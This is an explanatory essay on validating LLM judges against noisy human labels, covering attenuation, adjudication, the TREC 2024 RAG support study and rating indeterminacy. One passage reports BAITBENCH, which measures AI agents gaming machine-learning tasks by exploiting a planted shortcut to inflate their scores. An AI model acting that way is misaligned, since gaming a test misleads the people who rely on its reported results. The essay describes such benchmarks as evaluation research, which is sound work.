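Annotators who give scores on a scale also make mistakes, and random mistakes lower the correlation between a judge and a person. The psychologist Charles Spearman gave a formula for this effect, called **attenuation**, in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things* (1904):

observed correlation = true correlation × √(judge's reliability × annotator's reliability)

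**Reliability** is the share of the variation in someone's scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from error. It also equals the squared correlation between the scores and the true values, which is how Moss (2019) defines it in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*.

If two annotators measure the same thing, each with a reliability of 0.64, their scores correlate at √(0.64 × 0.64) = 0.64. A perfect judge has a reliability of 1, so its scores correlate with either annotator's at √(1 × 0.64) = 0.80. It can't do better because the remaining differences come from the annotator's errors. Spearman (1910) noted that a longer series of measurements doesn't reduce this effect at all, so scoring more items won't raise the limit.

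In this example, the highest correlation with people that a judge could reach is 0.80. Researchers often set the limit at the agreement between two people, which is only 0.64 here. A judge can therefore score 0.70, above that supposed limit, and may still have plenty of room to improve.

### Three different ceilings

The limit is higher when evaluators compare a judge with the average of several people. With two annotators, the average in this example has a reliability of 0.78. A perfect judge would correlate with it at √0.78 = 0.88, and a judge exactly as noisy as one annotator at √(0.64 × 0.78) = 0.71.

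*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) works out these limits for programs that grade essays. The usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which is about equal to Pearson's r if the program's scores have the same average and spread as the human ones. Uto checked the calculation on simulated essays with scores from 0 to 10. When each rater's error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the two raters' kappa with each other was 0.48, while a program that gave every essay its true score reached 0.80.

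He then applied it to two real collections of essays. ELLIPSE contains essays by learners of English, and ASAP contains essays by school students. The averages over the essay topics in ASAP and the scored traits in ELLIPSE were:

| | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| **One rater with another** | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| **Limit for a program as noisy as one rater** | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| **Limit for a perfect program** | 0.926 | 0.816 |
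| **Standard program based on the language model BERT** | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| **Stronger published program** | 0.817 | 0.685 |

On both collections, the stronger programs' agreement with human scores is higher than the agreement between two raters but still well below the limit for a perfect program. Their results come from somewhat different data splits and target scores, so Uto doesn't treat them as strictly comparable. All of the programs also learned from human scores, so they may have picked up the raters' shared habits, which would raise their agreement without making them more accurate.

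The three limits can differ widely. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) used spoken fluency ratings from 80 trained raters. A single rater's reliability was 0.371, so two raters would correlate at about 0.37. One rater's expected correlation with the consensus of all 80 was 0.60, and the measured value was 0.62. A perfect program could reach a correlation of 0.99 with that consensus.

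*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) compared LLMs with people on 20 evaluation tasks. It estimated an upper bound for judges from the average correlation between one person's answers and everyone's combined answers. The paper warns that a model may exceed this bound because the bound is only an estimate, but a judge can also exceed it by being less noisy than one person. With very few annotators, the bound can be too high because each person's own answers are part of the combined ones. For two annotators with a reliability of 0.64, the bound would be 0.91, but a perfect judge could reach only 0.88.

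Noisy labels can also make a mediocre judge look as good as a person. In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) used MNLI, a dataset in which five people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between the human majority and the majority answer of an LLM judge, Claude 3 Sonnet. On the 58% of items where all five people agreed, the judge's alpha was 0.83, compared with 1.00 for the people.

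This comparison is slightly unfair to the judge because the people's alpha is 1.00 only on items that Elangovan and colleagues selected for perfect agreement. Over the whole dataset, the judge benefits from being compared with a majority instead of individuals. The judge disagreed with all five people on 11% of the selected items, which is a more useful result. Repeated runs of the judge had an alpha of 0.96 with one another, so averaging more runs would remove very little of its error.

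### Errors that all run one way

Spearman's formula assumes that errors are random, meaning that they average out to zero, are unrelated to the true score, and are unrelated between the judge and the annotator. Omissions don't meet these conditions. If an annotator deducts a point for each flaw she notices, every flaw she misses leaves the score one point too high. A very bad summary may gain several points this way, while a flawless one gains none.

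One-sided errors change the level of the scores, which correlations don't measure. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 LLM judge set-ups with workers' ratings of AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. Each response had one rating from 1 to 9. The average ratings by occupation had a reliability of only 0.093, which would limit even a perfect judge to a correlation of about 0.30 with them. Lyu and Thompson stress that this limit depends on the assumptions of the formula used to calculate it.

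Random noise of this kind doesn't shift the average, but all 33 set-ups had a different average from the workers, and 29 had a lower one. The workers found 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the judges' figures ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, so the judges can't all be right. But if the workers overlooked some flaws, their ratings were too high, and part of the gap for the 29 stricter judges is the workers' error. We can't tell how much from the ratings, and Lyu and Thompson claim only to measure agreement with the workers.

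The correlation formula can still work when errors are one-sided. In the four-judge example, judge C behaves like a second annotator who is as good as the first, and its phi with the annotators is 0.55. The formula predicts a phi of √0.55 = 0.74 for a perfect judge, which is what judge A gets. The formula works here because the annotators miss flaws at random.

The formula fails when annotators tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose again that each annotator catches 90% of the easy half of flaws and 30% of the hard half. Each still catches 60% overall, so judge A's phi with one of them is still 0.74. But the two annotators' phi with each other rises to 0.72, so the formula puts the limit for a perfect judge at √0.72 = 0.85. An evaluator would wrongly conclude that judge A, which has made no mistakes, falls short. Uto acknowledges that, for essay scores, the real limit may be lower than his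 estimate if raters share a bias. In the extreme case, all annotators overlook the same 80 flaws and agree perfectly. The estimated limit is then 1.00, and judge B reaches it while judge A stays at 0.74.

Evaluators can also use the formula in reverse, dividing the observed correlation by the square root to estimate the true one. If the annotators' reliability is 0.55 and judge B always repeats its answers, its observed correlation of 1 is corrected to 1/0.74 = 1.35, which is impossible because no correlation can exceed 1. Moss gives an example of such an estimate. A small sample can produce one by chance, but a value far above 1 in a large sample suggests that the judge and the annotators share their errors. A judge that shares only some of the annotators' errors may get a corrected value of 0.95, which looks plausible but is still too high.

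## Reviewing the disagreements

Judges A and D produced the same four counts against the annotators' labels, even though judge A found every flaw and judge D raised 80 false alarms. To tell them apart, someone has to reread the 80 summaries that each judge marked and the annotators didn't. Researchers call this review **adjudication**, and it takes less work than relabelling all 1,000 summaries.

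### Setting up the review

The reviewer should be someone who has not labelled any of the items, because annotators have a reason to defend their answers. She needs the guidelines that the judge and the annotator followed, the full source text, and more time per item than the annotator had. If she reads as quickly as the annotator did, she will probably miss the same errors, such as a changed dose.

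The reviewer also shouldn't know which label came from the judge. The simplest way is to show her neither label, as Nahum and colleagues did when they rechecked labels that their models had contradicted. In a long text, though, she may miss the disputed phrase, so the evaluator can point to it and ask whether it contains a flaw, using the same wording whether the judge or a human marked it. The evaluator has to remove any explanation that the judge wrote, because its style would reveal the source.

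A reviewer who knows that every item is disputed also knows that either the judge or the annotator marked a flaw in each one, so it helps to mix in items on which they agreed. She must also be able to answer that both labels are wrong or that both are defensible, so that she doesn't have to choose one side in every ambiguous case.

### From disputed items to accuracy

The review shows how much more accurate one side is than the other, even if nobody checks the items on which they agree. On those items the judge and the annotator gave the same label, so they are either both right or both wrong. Counting a disputed item as a "win" for whichever side the reviewer finds right:

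judge's accuracy = (share of items that are agreed and right) + (disagreement rate × judge's share of wins)

annotator's accuracy = (share of items that are agreed and right) + (disagreement rate × annotator's share of wins)

The review doesn't reveal the first term, but it is the same in both lines and disappears when one subtracts them:

judge's accuracy − annotator's accuracy = disagreement rate × (judge's share of wins − annotator's share of wins)

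In the earlier table of 200 summaries, the judge and the annotator disagree on 30, or 15%. Suppose the reviewer finds a real flaw in 14 of the 20 summaries that only the judge marked, and in 6 of the 10 that only the annotator marked. The judge is then right on 18 of the 30, counting the 4 it correctly left unmarked, and the annotator is right on the other 12. Across all 200 summaries, the judge's accuracy is higher by 0.15 × (0.60 − 0.40), or 3 percentage points.

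With a reviewer who makes no mistakes, the four judges from the earlier example come out as follows:

| Judge | Disagreements in 1,000 | Judge right | Annotators right | Judge's lead in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 80 | 80 | 0 | +8 points |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 96 | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| **D** | 80 | 0 | 80 | −8 points |

All four leads are correct, and A and D are now 16 points apart. But a missed flaw and a false alarm lower accuracy equally, so an evaluator who cares more about one of them should also report the wins separately for each kind of disagreement.

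Nahum and colleagues found that 84 of the 182 labels their models contradicted were wrong. The other 98 were right, so by the formula the models were about 2 points less accurate than the original labels over all 640 texts. The difference varied by dataset, from 8 points more accurate on BEGIN to 10 points less accurate on PAWS.

### The TREC 2024 support study

*Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of this kind on a large set of human labels. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model looks up documents and then writes an answer that cites them. The study covered 45 submissions from participating systems and 36 search topics, such as how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. GPT-4o and assessors from the National Institute of Standards and Technology each judged whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no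 support to the sentence that cited it. The flaw in this case is missing support. To save money, they checked only the first passage that each sentence cited.

On 22 topics, the assessors worked from scratch and made 6,742 judgements. On the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label before making each of their 4,165 judgements. The results were:

| | From scratch | GPT-4o's label shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Same label** | 56% | 72% |
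| **GPT-4o saw more support** | 31% | 20% |
| **Assessor saw more support** | 13% | 8% |
| **Kendall's tau, one system on one topic** | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| **Kendall's tau, systems averaged over topics** | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The correlations are for what Thakur and colleagues call weighted precision, the average score of an answer's citations. A citation scores 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. When the assessors labeled from scratch, their scores for single answers correlated only moderately with GPT-4o's, but the two rankings of the 45 submissions were close. The assessors were generally stricter than GPT-4o.

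Thakur and colleagues describe the agreement as high and take the rankings as evidence that LLMs could replace people for this task. That is reasonable if the aim is to rank systems, but the case is weaker for judging single sentences, because the published percentages for the from-scratch topics give a kappa of only about 0.33.

They then drew 15 random disagreements per topic, 537 in all, and had an independent person label them from scratch. On the from-scratch topics, this reviewer chose GPT-4o's label 51% of the time, the assessor's 31%, and the remaining label in the other 18% of cases. The disagreement rate there was 44%, so the formula gives GPT-4o a lead of 0.44 × (0.51 − 0.31), or about 9 points. With roughly 330 reviewed items, the margin is about 4 points either way. (It is a rough figure, because every topic contributed the same number of items however many disagreements it had.)

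The assessors' mistakes came mostly from careless reading. They sometimes chose "no support" although the passage stated the fact outright in the middle or at the end. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, the longer version of the paper, describes an answer that said Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The passage gave both ages and called the romance "perfectly age-appropriate", but the assessor found no support. These passages typically had only 500 to 1,000 characters, so people can overlook facts even in a single paragraph.

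Such a mistake is a false alarm, because the assessor reported that support was missing when the passage provided it. The assessors also made omissions, occasionally accepting a sentence that the passage didn't support at all. Thakur and colleagues suspect that in these cases the assessors relied on what they already knew about the topic.

### How far the TREC result goes

GPT-4o also made mistakes. It treated police and security specialists as the same, and it sometimes labeled a sentence fully supported without accounting for its ending. It also chose "partial support" for passages that were on the same topic as a sentence but supported none of it. The reviewer rejected its label in about half of the disputed cases, so doing better than the assessors doesn't make it a reliable judge.

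The result also depends on one reviewer. If she read "partial support" more generously than the guidelines intended, the number of wins for each side would change. She labelled half of the disputed sentences "full support", while the assessors had labelled 47% of them "no support" and GPT-4o had labelled about half "partial support". The disagreements seem to come as much from three different ideas of where the boundaries between labels lie as from mistakes.

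Agreement from a second model doesn't settle whether the first is right, because models with similar habits will agree either way. Thakur and colleagues gave the same 537 items to Llama 3.1 405B, which had a kappa of 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors on the from-scratch topics. But like GPT-4o, Llama chose "partial support" about half the time, and Thakur and colleagues conclude that different LLMs are likely to produce similar labels.

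The reviewer's kappa was 0.29 with GPT-4o and −0.03 with the assessors. Both values are low partly because the sample contains only disagreements, so whenever the reviewer matched GPT-4o, she contradicted the assessor. With yes-or-no labels, a reviewer who sided with each half the time would have a kappa near zero with both, even if all three agreed on every item outside the sample. The kappas are therefore informative only in comparison with each other, and the negative value doesn't mean that the assessors did worse than chance on the task as a whole.

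### Reviewers who see the judge's answer first

When the TREC assessors could see GPT-4o's label, their agreement with it rose from 56% to 72%. The topics also differed, which may explain part of the rise. Seeing the label may also have prompted assessors to look again and find support they would have missed, or they may have just accepted the label.

When assessors saw GPT-4o's label and changed it, the independent reviewer sided with them in 37% of cases and with GPT-4o in 52%. The assessors' corrections were therefore not especially reliable, though the assessors did slightly better than on the topics judged from scratch. This is evidence against Thakur and colleagues' suggestion that assessors who saw the label tended to accept it unless GPT-4o had made an obvious mistake, because the reviewer should then have usually sided with the assessors.

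Psychologists call the tendency to stay too close to a starting value **anchoring**. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay from the University of New Hampshire, warns that people who start from a judge's scores and correct them often end up rubber-stamping them, especially under time pressure. If the developer then uses the corrected scores to improve the judge, the judge learns partly from its own scores.

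Experiments on other tasks support the warning. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo and colleagues, 2024), people assessed legal cases from testimonies with help from an AI system. When the system was wrong, people who recorded their own judgement before seeing its assessment were more accurate than people who saw its assessment first. When the system was right, seeing its assessment first seemed to help in one experiment, but the difference was not significant in a second, larger one.

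Anchoring also makes the reviewer's errors resemble the judge's. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people sorted patterns of dark and light cells with help from an AI system that was consistently wrong about one type of pattern. They made more errors than unassisted people on that type and almost none on the others. Warning people may not be enough. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, warnings reduced errors in two experiments, but in a third, a general warning did not stop people from following wrong suggestions while they had the system's help. The effect could be larger or smaller for people who review summaries.

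Even moderate anchoring can make the judge look more accurate than the annotator when it isn't. Suppose the two are equally accurate, each right on half of the 30 disputed summaries. If a reviewer adopts the judge's label without checking in 40% of cases and decides the rest correctly, the reviewer sides with the judge in 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of cases. The formula then gives the judge a lead of 0.15 × (0.70 − 0.30), or 6 percentage points.

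The 2023 MT-Bench study shows how much the result of a review depends on the question and the set-up. When an annotator's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the annotator GPT-4's judgement and asked whether it was reasonable. Annotators called it reasonable in 75% of cases but were willing to change their own choice in only 34%. A person can find a verdict reasonable and still think it wrong, so the first figure favours GPT-4 even though the annotators stood by their own choices about two-thirds of the time. The annotators had made those choices before seeing GPT-4's judgement, but they were reviewing their own disagreements and knew which verdict was whose.

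Hiding the judge's answer also has a drawback. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* points out that people who grade long responses against complicated criteria without help tend to overlook relevant details and interpret the criteria differently. This is one motive for proposals to divide the work between people and judges in other ways. A reviewer can get some of the benefit of both hiding and showing the answer by recording her own label first, then looking at the disputed phrase and recording a second label. Keeping both labels lets the evaluator see how often the judge's mark changed the reviewer's mind.

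### The people in the comparison

A judge's lead also depends on who the annotators were. SAFE is a program that splits a long answer into single facts and checks each one with Google Search. In the 2024 paper that introduced it, by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, SAFE agreed with crowdworkers on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers then checked 100 random disagreements themselves, with full internet access, and found that SAFE was right in 76 and the crowdworkers were right in 19. The formula gives SAFE a lead of 0.28 × (0.76 − 0.19), or about 16 percentage points.

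The researchers described this performance as "superhuman". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, rightly objected that SAFE had beaten underpaid crowdworkers, not professional fact-checkers. The crowdworkers had also checked the facts against Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web, so part of its lead may come from better sources. The review supports the claim that SAFE was more accurate than this set of labels. Comparing it with experts would require collecting their labels and reviewing the disagreements again.

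### Reviews that find the judge at fault

In other checks, the judge seems to be the one that missed the flaws. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o-mini in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* to decide whether models' responses to harmful requests were harmful. To test this judge, they took 100 responses it had labelled harmful and 100 it had labelled safe. Two of the researchers labelled all 200 without seeing any automated labels or knowing which model had written each response, and then resolved their disagreements.

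The judge matched these labels on 186 responses. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, it passed a response that the people considered harmful. No new reviewer reread the 14, so these are the judge's errors only if the people were right. The labels are a fairly strong reference, though, because two people labeled the responses blind and then resolved their differences. Disagreements that nearly all run in one direction are also unlikely to be random.

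Kumar and colleagues conclude that the harmful-response rates in their paper are mild underestimates, but the error may be larger. Of the sampled responses that the judge passed, 13% were harmful, and the judge passed about 90% of the responses from models trained with their new method. If 13% of those were also harmful, the true rate for these models would be about 22% instead of the reported 10%. It is probably below 22%, because the sample also included responses from models without safety training, which produce harmful responses far more often.

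Claude Sonnet 5 matched the human labels on 82% of the responses, the lowest rate among the four judges tested. Kumar and colleagues don't report whether it was stricter or more lenient than the human labelers.

Two judges can also agree and both be wrong. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measures how often AI agents inflate their scores on machine learning tasks by exploiting a planted shortcut. It used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as judges, and they agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs. People then labelled 31 runs without seeing the judges' verdicts. Each judge matched the human label on 19 of the 25 runs that received a clear answer from everyone.

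More worryingly, the human label contradicted both judges on 5 of the 23 labelled runs where they agreed. Prasad and colleagues chose difficult cases on purpose and don't treat these figures as an estimate of overall accuracy. They don't report whether the judges missed cheating or flagged it where there was none, and the human labels may contain mistakes. But a review of only the runs where the judges disagreed would have missed those five.

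### Flaws that neither side marked

Judge B gives the same labels as the annotators, so there are no disagreements to review, and the errors they share go unnoticed. Both passed 880 summaries, of which 80 (about 9%) are flawed, and those 80 make up 40% of all the flaws. The formula correctly puts B's lead over the annotators at zero, but it doesn't measure the flaws that both miss.

Medical researchers have argued about this problem for decades under the name **discrepant analysis**. A laboratory runs a new test and a comparison test on every specimen. Where the results differ, it uses a third test to settle them, then recalculates the new test's sensitivity and specificity from the corrected table. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* found that the resulting estimates are usually too high. Hadgu (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific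 Method*, cites an invented example in which the procedure raised the estimates markedly. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that methodologists typically advise against the procedure.

The bias arises because the third test can remove apparent errors but never add them. It is run only on specimens where the first two tests disagreed. If its result matches the new test's, an error is removed from the table, and otherwise the table stays the same.

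Judge C, for example, finds 120 of the 200 flaws, and its apparent sensitivity of 60% happens to be correct. Suppose a perfect reviewer examines its 96 disagreements with the annotators. She confirms 48 flaws that only the judge marked and 48 that only the annotators marked. Together with the 72 that both marked, this makes 168 known flaws, of which the judge found 120, or 71%. This estimate is too high because the 32 flaws that both the judge and the annotators missed are still not counted.

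A careless reviewer can also inflate a judge's overall score. Judge C agrees with the annotators on 90.4% of the summaries. If the reviewer tossed a coin for each of the 96 disagreements, she would side with the judge on about 48 of them, and its "corrected" accuracy would rise to 95.2%. A perfect reviewer would produce the same figure, although C's true accuracy is 92%. Evaluators should therefore be suspicious of any agreement figure that rises after adjudication. The difference between the number of disagreements decided for the judge and the number decided for the annotators doesn't have this problem. For judge C, it is zero with either reviewer.

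Laboratories still differ in how they treat such results. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* investigated 62 discrepant results, left 34 unresolved, and reported that agreement on positive results had improved to 95.3%. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* was more cautious. A third test agreed with the new one in 55 of 86 disagreements, but the researchers changed no results. They reasoned that the third test had covered only disputed specimens and was itself a molecular test with its own limits. An evaluator who uses another language model to resolve disagreements between a judge and an annotator should have the same reservations.

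### Sampling the items on which both agree

The remedy is to review some of the agreed items as well. For judge B, suppose a reviewer reads a random sample of 100 of the 880 unmarked summaries and finds 9 with a flaw. That suggests about 79 of the 880 are flawed. If the 120 marked summaries all have real flaws, which a second small sample could check, the judge found 120 of about 199 flawed summaries, or 60%.

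The estimate is imprecise. With 9 flawed summaries in 100, the 95% interval for the flawed share runs from about 5% to 16%, so judge B's sensitivity could be anywhere from 46% to 74%. But even the top of that range is well below the perfect score it gets against the annotators' labels.

A very small sample can be falsely reassuring. If 9% of the unmarked summaries are flawed, a random sample of 30 will contain no flawed ones about 6% of the time. Even if 100 sampled summaries were all clean, the evaluator could conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than about 3% are flawed, which still allows for about 26 missed flaws among the 880. When flaws are rare, the evaluator has to read many agreed items to find a few omissions. The evaluator can work more efficiently by sampling more heavily where omissions seem likely, such as in summaries of long records, and then weighting the results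 to represent the full set.

The reviewer also has to find flaws that both the judge and the annotators missed, with no marks showing where to look. If she reads as fast as the annotators and has the same gaps in her knowledge, she may pass the same 80 summaries. This part of the review therefore needs the most thorough reader, and it makes sense to have an expert read 100 agreed items slowly before paying for a review of every disagreement.

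## When more than one label is reasonable

Even a slow, expert review leaves some disputes unresolved, because careful people can read the same sentence differently. When more than one label for an item is reasonable, which researchers call **rating indeterminacy**, the judge and the annotator can disagree without either being wrong. An evaluator who treats a difference of interpretation as an omission "corrects" an annotator who made no mistake, while the opposite error leaves a real flaw unmarked.

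### Telling an omission from an interpretation

The two can look alike. Suppose a judge marks both of these sentences in a medical summary, and the annotator marks neither:

- **"Kidney function remained stable."** The record gives a creatinine value of 1.1 on page 6 and 1.9 on page 31.
- **"She tolerated the new drug well."** A nurse's note on page 12 mentions two days of mild nausea.

When the evaluator shows the annotator the pages, she says that she never saw the value on page 31, and she marks the kidney sentence at once. Her failure to mark it earlier was an omission, although the sentence had seemed to depend on how much change the word "stable" allows. She had read the nausea note, even though it looks like a detail that an annotator would read past. She still thinks "well" is fair for such a mild side effect, so the nausea sentence is open to interpretation.

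A working test for a disagreement between the judge and an annotator is to show the annotator the evidence and see whether she changes her label. If she does, she probably overlooked something. If she keeps it, the disagreement is probably about what counts as a flaw.

The test can mislead in both directions. An annotator may change her label out of deference, just because she was shown a passage. An evaluator can check for this by mixing in passages that contradict nothing. If the annotator changes her label on 10% of those, some of her other changes are probably deference too. The evidence may also make her stricter about what counts as a flaw, so it helps to ask first whether she had noticed the passage.

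An annotator may also keep her label even when she has missed something. She may not want to admit the mistake, or she may lack the training to see why a creatinine value of 1.9 matters. In the MT-Bench study, annotators called GPT-4's verdict reasonable much more often than they changed their own. Many of those disputes may have been matters of interpretation, but reluctance to back down would produce the same pattern. A second expert who has not labelled the item can help distinguish differences of interpretation from reluctance.

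For some flaws, such as a condescending tone, the evaluator has no passage to show. The test also works only after somebody has found the evidence, so it can't reveal a flaw that both the judge and the annotators missed.

### Letting raters choose every reasonable label

Most annotation forms allow only one label per item. An annotator who finds both "flaw" and "no flaw" reasonable has to pick one, and the data doesn't record that she also found the other reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking instead for a **response set**, which contains every label the annotator considers reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, the possible sets are "flaw", "no flaw", and both.

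The evaluator then works out, for each label, what share of the sets include it. These shares can add up to more than 1. She does the same for the judge by running it several times on each item, and compares the two:

distance = average over items of Σ (judge's share − people's share)²

The sum runs over the labels, and a smaller distance is better. Suppose ten people and two judges, each run ten times, assess the sentence about the drug:

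| | Only "flaw" | Both | Only "no flaw" | "Flaw" if forced to pick one | Share of sets with "flaw" | Share with "no flaw" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 of 10 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| **Judge E** | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 of 10 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| **Judge F** | 2 | 0 | 8 | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Judge E gives the same response sets as the people. But when forced to choose, the five undecided people pick "no flaw", while judge E picks "flaw" whenever its response set contains both labels. With single labels, judge E therefore disagrees with the majority of the people, while judge F matches them perfectly. With response sets, judge E ranks above judge F, because its distance is 0 and judge F's is (0.7 − 0.2)² = 0.25.

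This can affect decisions. Suppose a hospital sends a summary to a doctor if at least half of raters could reasonably call it flawed. The hospital would send this summary if it relied on the human raters or judge E, but not if it relied on judge F.

Guerdan and colleagues report that the choice of elicitation method can change which judge looks best. When five commercial models rated toxic comments, the judge chosen by the usual methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allows for indeterminacy. A larger experiment used eight models and 11 rating tasks. When the task was to rate the fluency of summaries, a comparison of single labels favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest to the human raters' estimate of the share of summaries that were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo increased the error in the judge's estimate of that share by 28 percentage points.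 On another task, both methods ranked the same judge first.

The existing datasets held only single human labels, so Guerdan and colleagues used real response sets from the judges and simulated the human ones. They varied β, the probability that a rater who picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. In the example above, five of the eight people who picked "no flaw" also accepted "flaw", so β is 0.63. For the fluency task, the judges' own β values ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. The results show how far single labels could mislead an evaluator if people behave somewhat like the judges, but nobody has yet measured whether they do on these tasks.

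The comparison also favours response sets by design, because Guerdan and colleagues scored each choice of judge by how well it reproduced decisions they had defined from response sets. That is the right target for the hospital above, but a poor one for a developer who wants to know which label people would pick if they had to choose one.

The best single-label measure did nearly as well as response sets when β was below about 0.2 to 0.3. This measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the people's distribution of labels to the judge's, which measures how far one distribution is from the other. The reverse direction did worse. When β is higher, evaluators who already have single labels can collect both single labels and response sets for 100 items and estimate the rest. In the simulations, this worked almost as well as having complete response sets.

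Removing the ambiguity beforehand takes even less effort. A guideline could state that a patient can tolerate a drug well despite mild side effects, or the form could offer "maybe" when both labels are reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues recommend this wherever possible.

None of this helps with the kidney sentence. An annotator who never saw page 31 has no doubt to record, so she chooses only "no flaw". If all ten annotators do this, the people's shares are 0 for "flaw" and 1 for "no flaw". A judge that finds the flaw and chooses only "flaw" then has a distance of 1 + 1 = 2, the largest possible, while a judge that overlooks it has a distance of 0. The paper's full model allows for such errors by distinguishing the set of labels a rater gives from the set she would give after careful work. But the main experiments assume that the two sets are the same, and we can't tell from the ratings alone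 how they differ.

### Separating clear items from contested ones

An evaluator who has several single labels per item can use the disagreement among them. Elangovan and colleagues recommend **stratifying by uncertainty**, which takes three steps:

1. For each item, calculate the share of annotators who chose the most common label. If three of five agree, it is 60%.
2. Group the items by this share.
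3. Compare the judge with the majority label separately in each group.

Their results for MNLI showed that a judge could match people's overall agreement and still fall well short on the unanimous items. The pattern was stronger in SNLI, a similar dataset of sentence pairs, again with Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge:

| Items | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha, judge and majority | Agreement, judge and majority |
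|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | 100% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 76% |
| **All five people agree** | 55% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 80% |
| **Four of five agree** | 28% | 0.39 | 0.62 | 76% |
| **Three or fewer agree** | 15% | 0.03 | 0.37 | 61% |

The judge's overall alpha is only 0.05 below the people's, but the judge contradicted the unanimous label on one in five of the clearest items. The contested items make this hard to see in the overall score, because even a poor judge can compare well with people who disagree. If two annotators give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, they agree with each other 0% of the time, while a judge that answers at random agrees with each of them half the time. Elangovan and colleagues confirmed this with simulated labels, where a random labeller appeared to match or outperform people when many items were uncertain.

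For questions of taste, they also compare whole distributions of ratings, so that the evaluator doesn't have to reduce the human ratings to one correct answer. The evaluator groups items by their median human rating. Within each group, she works out how often people gave each rating (P) and how often the judge did (M), and calculates the **Jensen-Shannon divergence**:

JS = ½ Σ P log₂(P/Q) + ½ Σ M log₂(M/Q), where Q = (P + M)/2

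This is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no rating in common. The final figure is the average over the groups, weighted by group size.

A chart of the same distributions showed a problem with Mistral Large 2 as a judge of summary coherence. Its alpha with the median human rating was 0.49, not far below the alpha of 0.55 among the human raters. But it never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, although the median human rating was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries. A developer would not have learned this from the alpha, but after seeing the chart could try to correct it in the judge's instructions.

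Pooling the ratings also loses information, as Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose three annotators label each of 100 summaries, and a majority passes every summary. In 30 of them, one annotator marks a flaw, so 10% of the 300 labels are "flaw". If a judge marks a flaw in only 10 summaries, all from the other 70, then 10% of its labels are also "flaw". The divergence is 0, even though the judge and the annotators marked flaws in different summaries. The measure also has the weakness shown with judge F, because single labels can produce matching distributions when the underlying views differ.

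### Unanimous annotators who are all wrong

Elangovan and colleagues argue that a judge that differs from people who are certain of their labels can have serious deficiencies, especially in medicine. This is probably right for most SNLI items, because each is just two sentences, with little to overlook. With a 40-page record, however, all the annotators may agree because they all missed the same relevant page.

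Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 summaries are flawed, and that each annotator catches 90% of the easy half of flaws and 30% of the hard half, with no false alarms. Five annotators would all miss a given hard flaw with probability 0.7⁵ ≈ 17%, and would almost never all miss an easy one. They would be unanimous on about 876 summaries and wrong on 17 of those. A perfect judge would therefore contradict a unanimous label about 2% of the time, far less than the 20% on SNLI. With three annotators, all three would miss about 34 flaws.

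Those figures depend on each annotator having some chance of noticing each flaw. If the evaluator gave all of them the same excerpt and it left out page 31, every flaw that only page 31 reveals would be among the unanimous items. In the stratified results, a judge that had the full record would then look worst on the items where the human labels seem most secure. The distributions wouldn't reveal the problem, because 100% of the labels on those items would be "no flaw".

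Stratifying still makes it easier to look for omissions. A judge usually contradicts every annotator on only a few items, and a difference of interpretation is less likely to explain those disagreements. The evaluator can show the annotators the judge's evidence for these items first.

### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) test whether the judge would represent a group of annotators at least as well as one of the group's own members does. The test needs at least three annotators who label the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items. With only two annotators, leaving one out would leave a single person's opinion to compare with instead of a consensus.

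The test works as follows:

1. **Leave out one annotator.** For each item, calculate what share of the remaining annotators chose the same label as the judge, and what share chose the same label as the annotator who was left out. (Graded scores use the size of the error instead.)
2. **Count who did at least as well.** The judge's **advantage probability** is the share of items on which its score is at least as high as the left-out annotator's. The annotator's is the reverse. Ties count for both, so the two can add up to more than 1.
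3. **Allow for cost.** People are slower and more expensive, so the evaluator subtracts a cost parameter, ε, from the annotator's figure. The suggested values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
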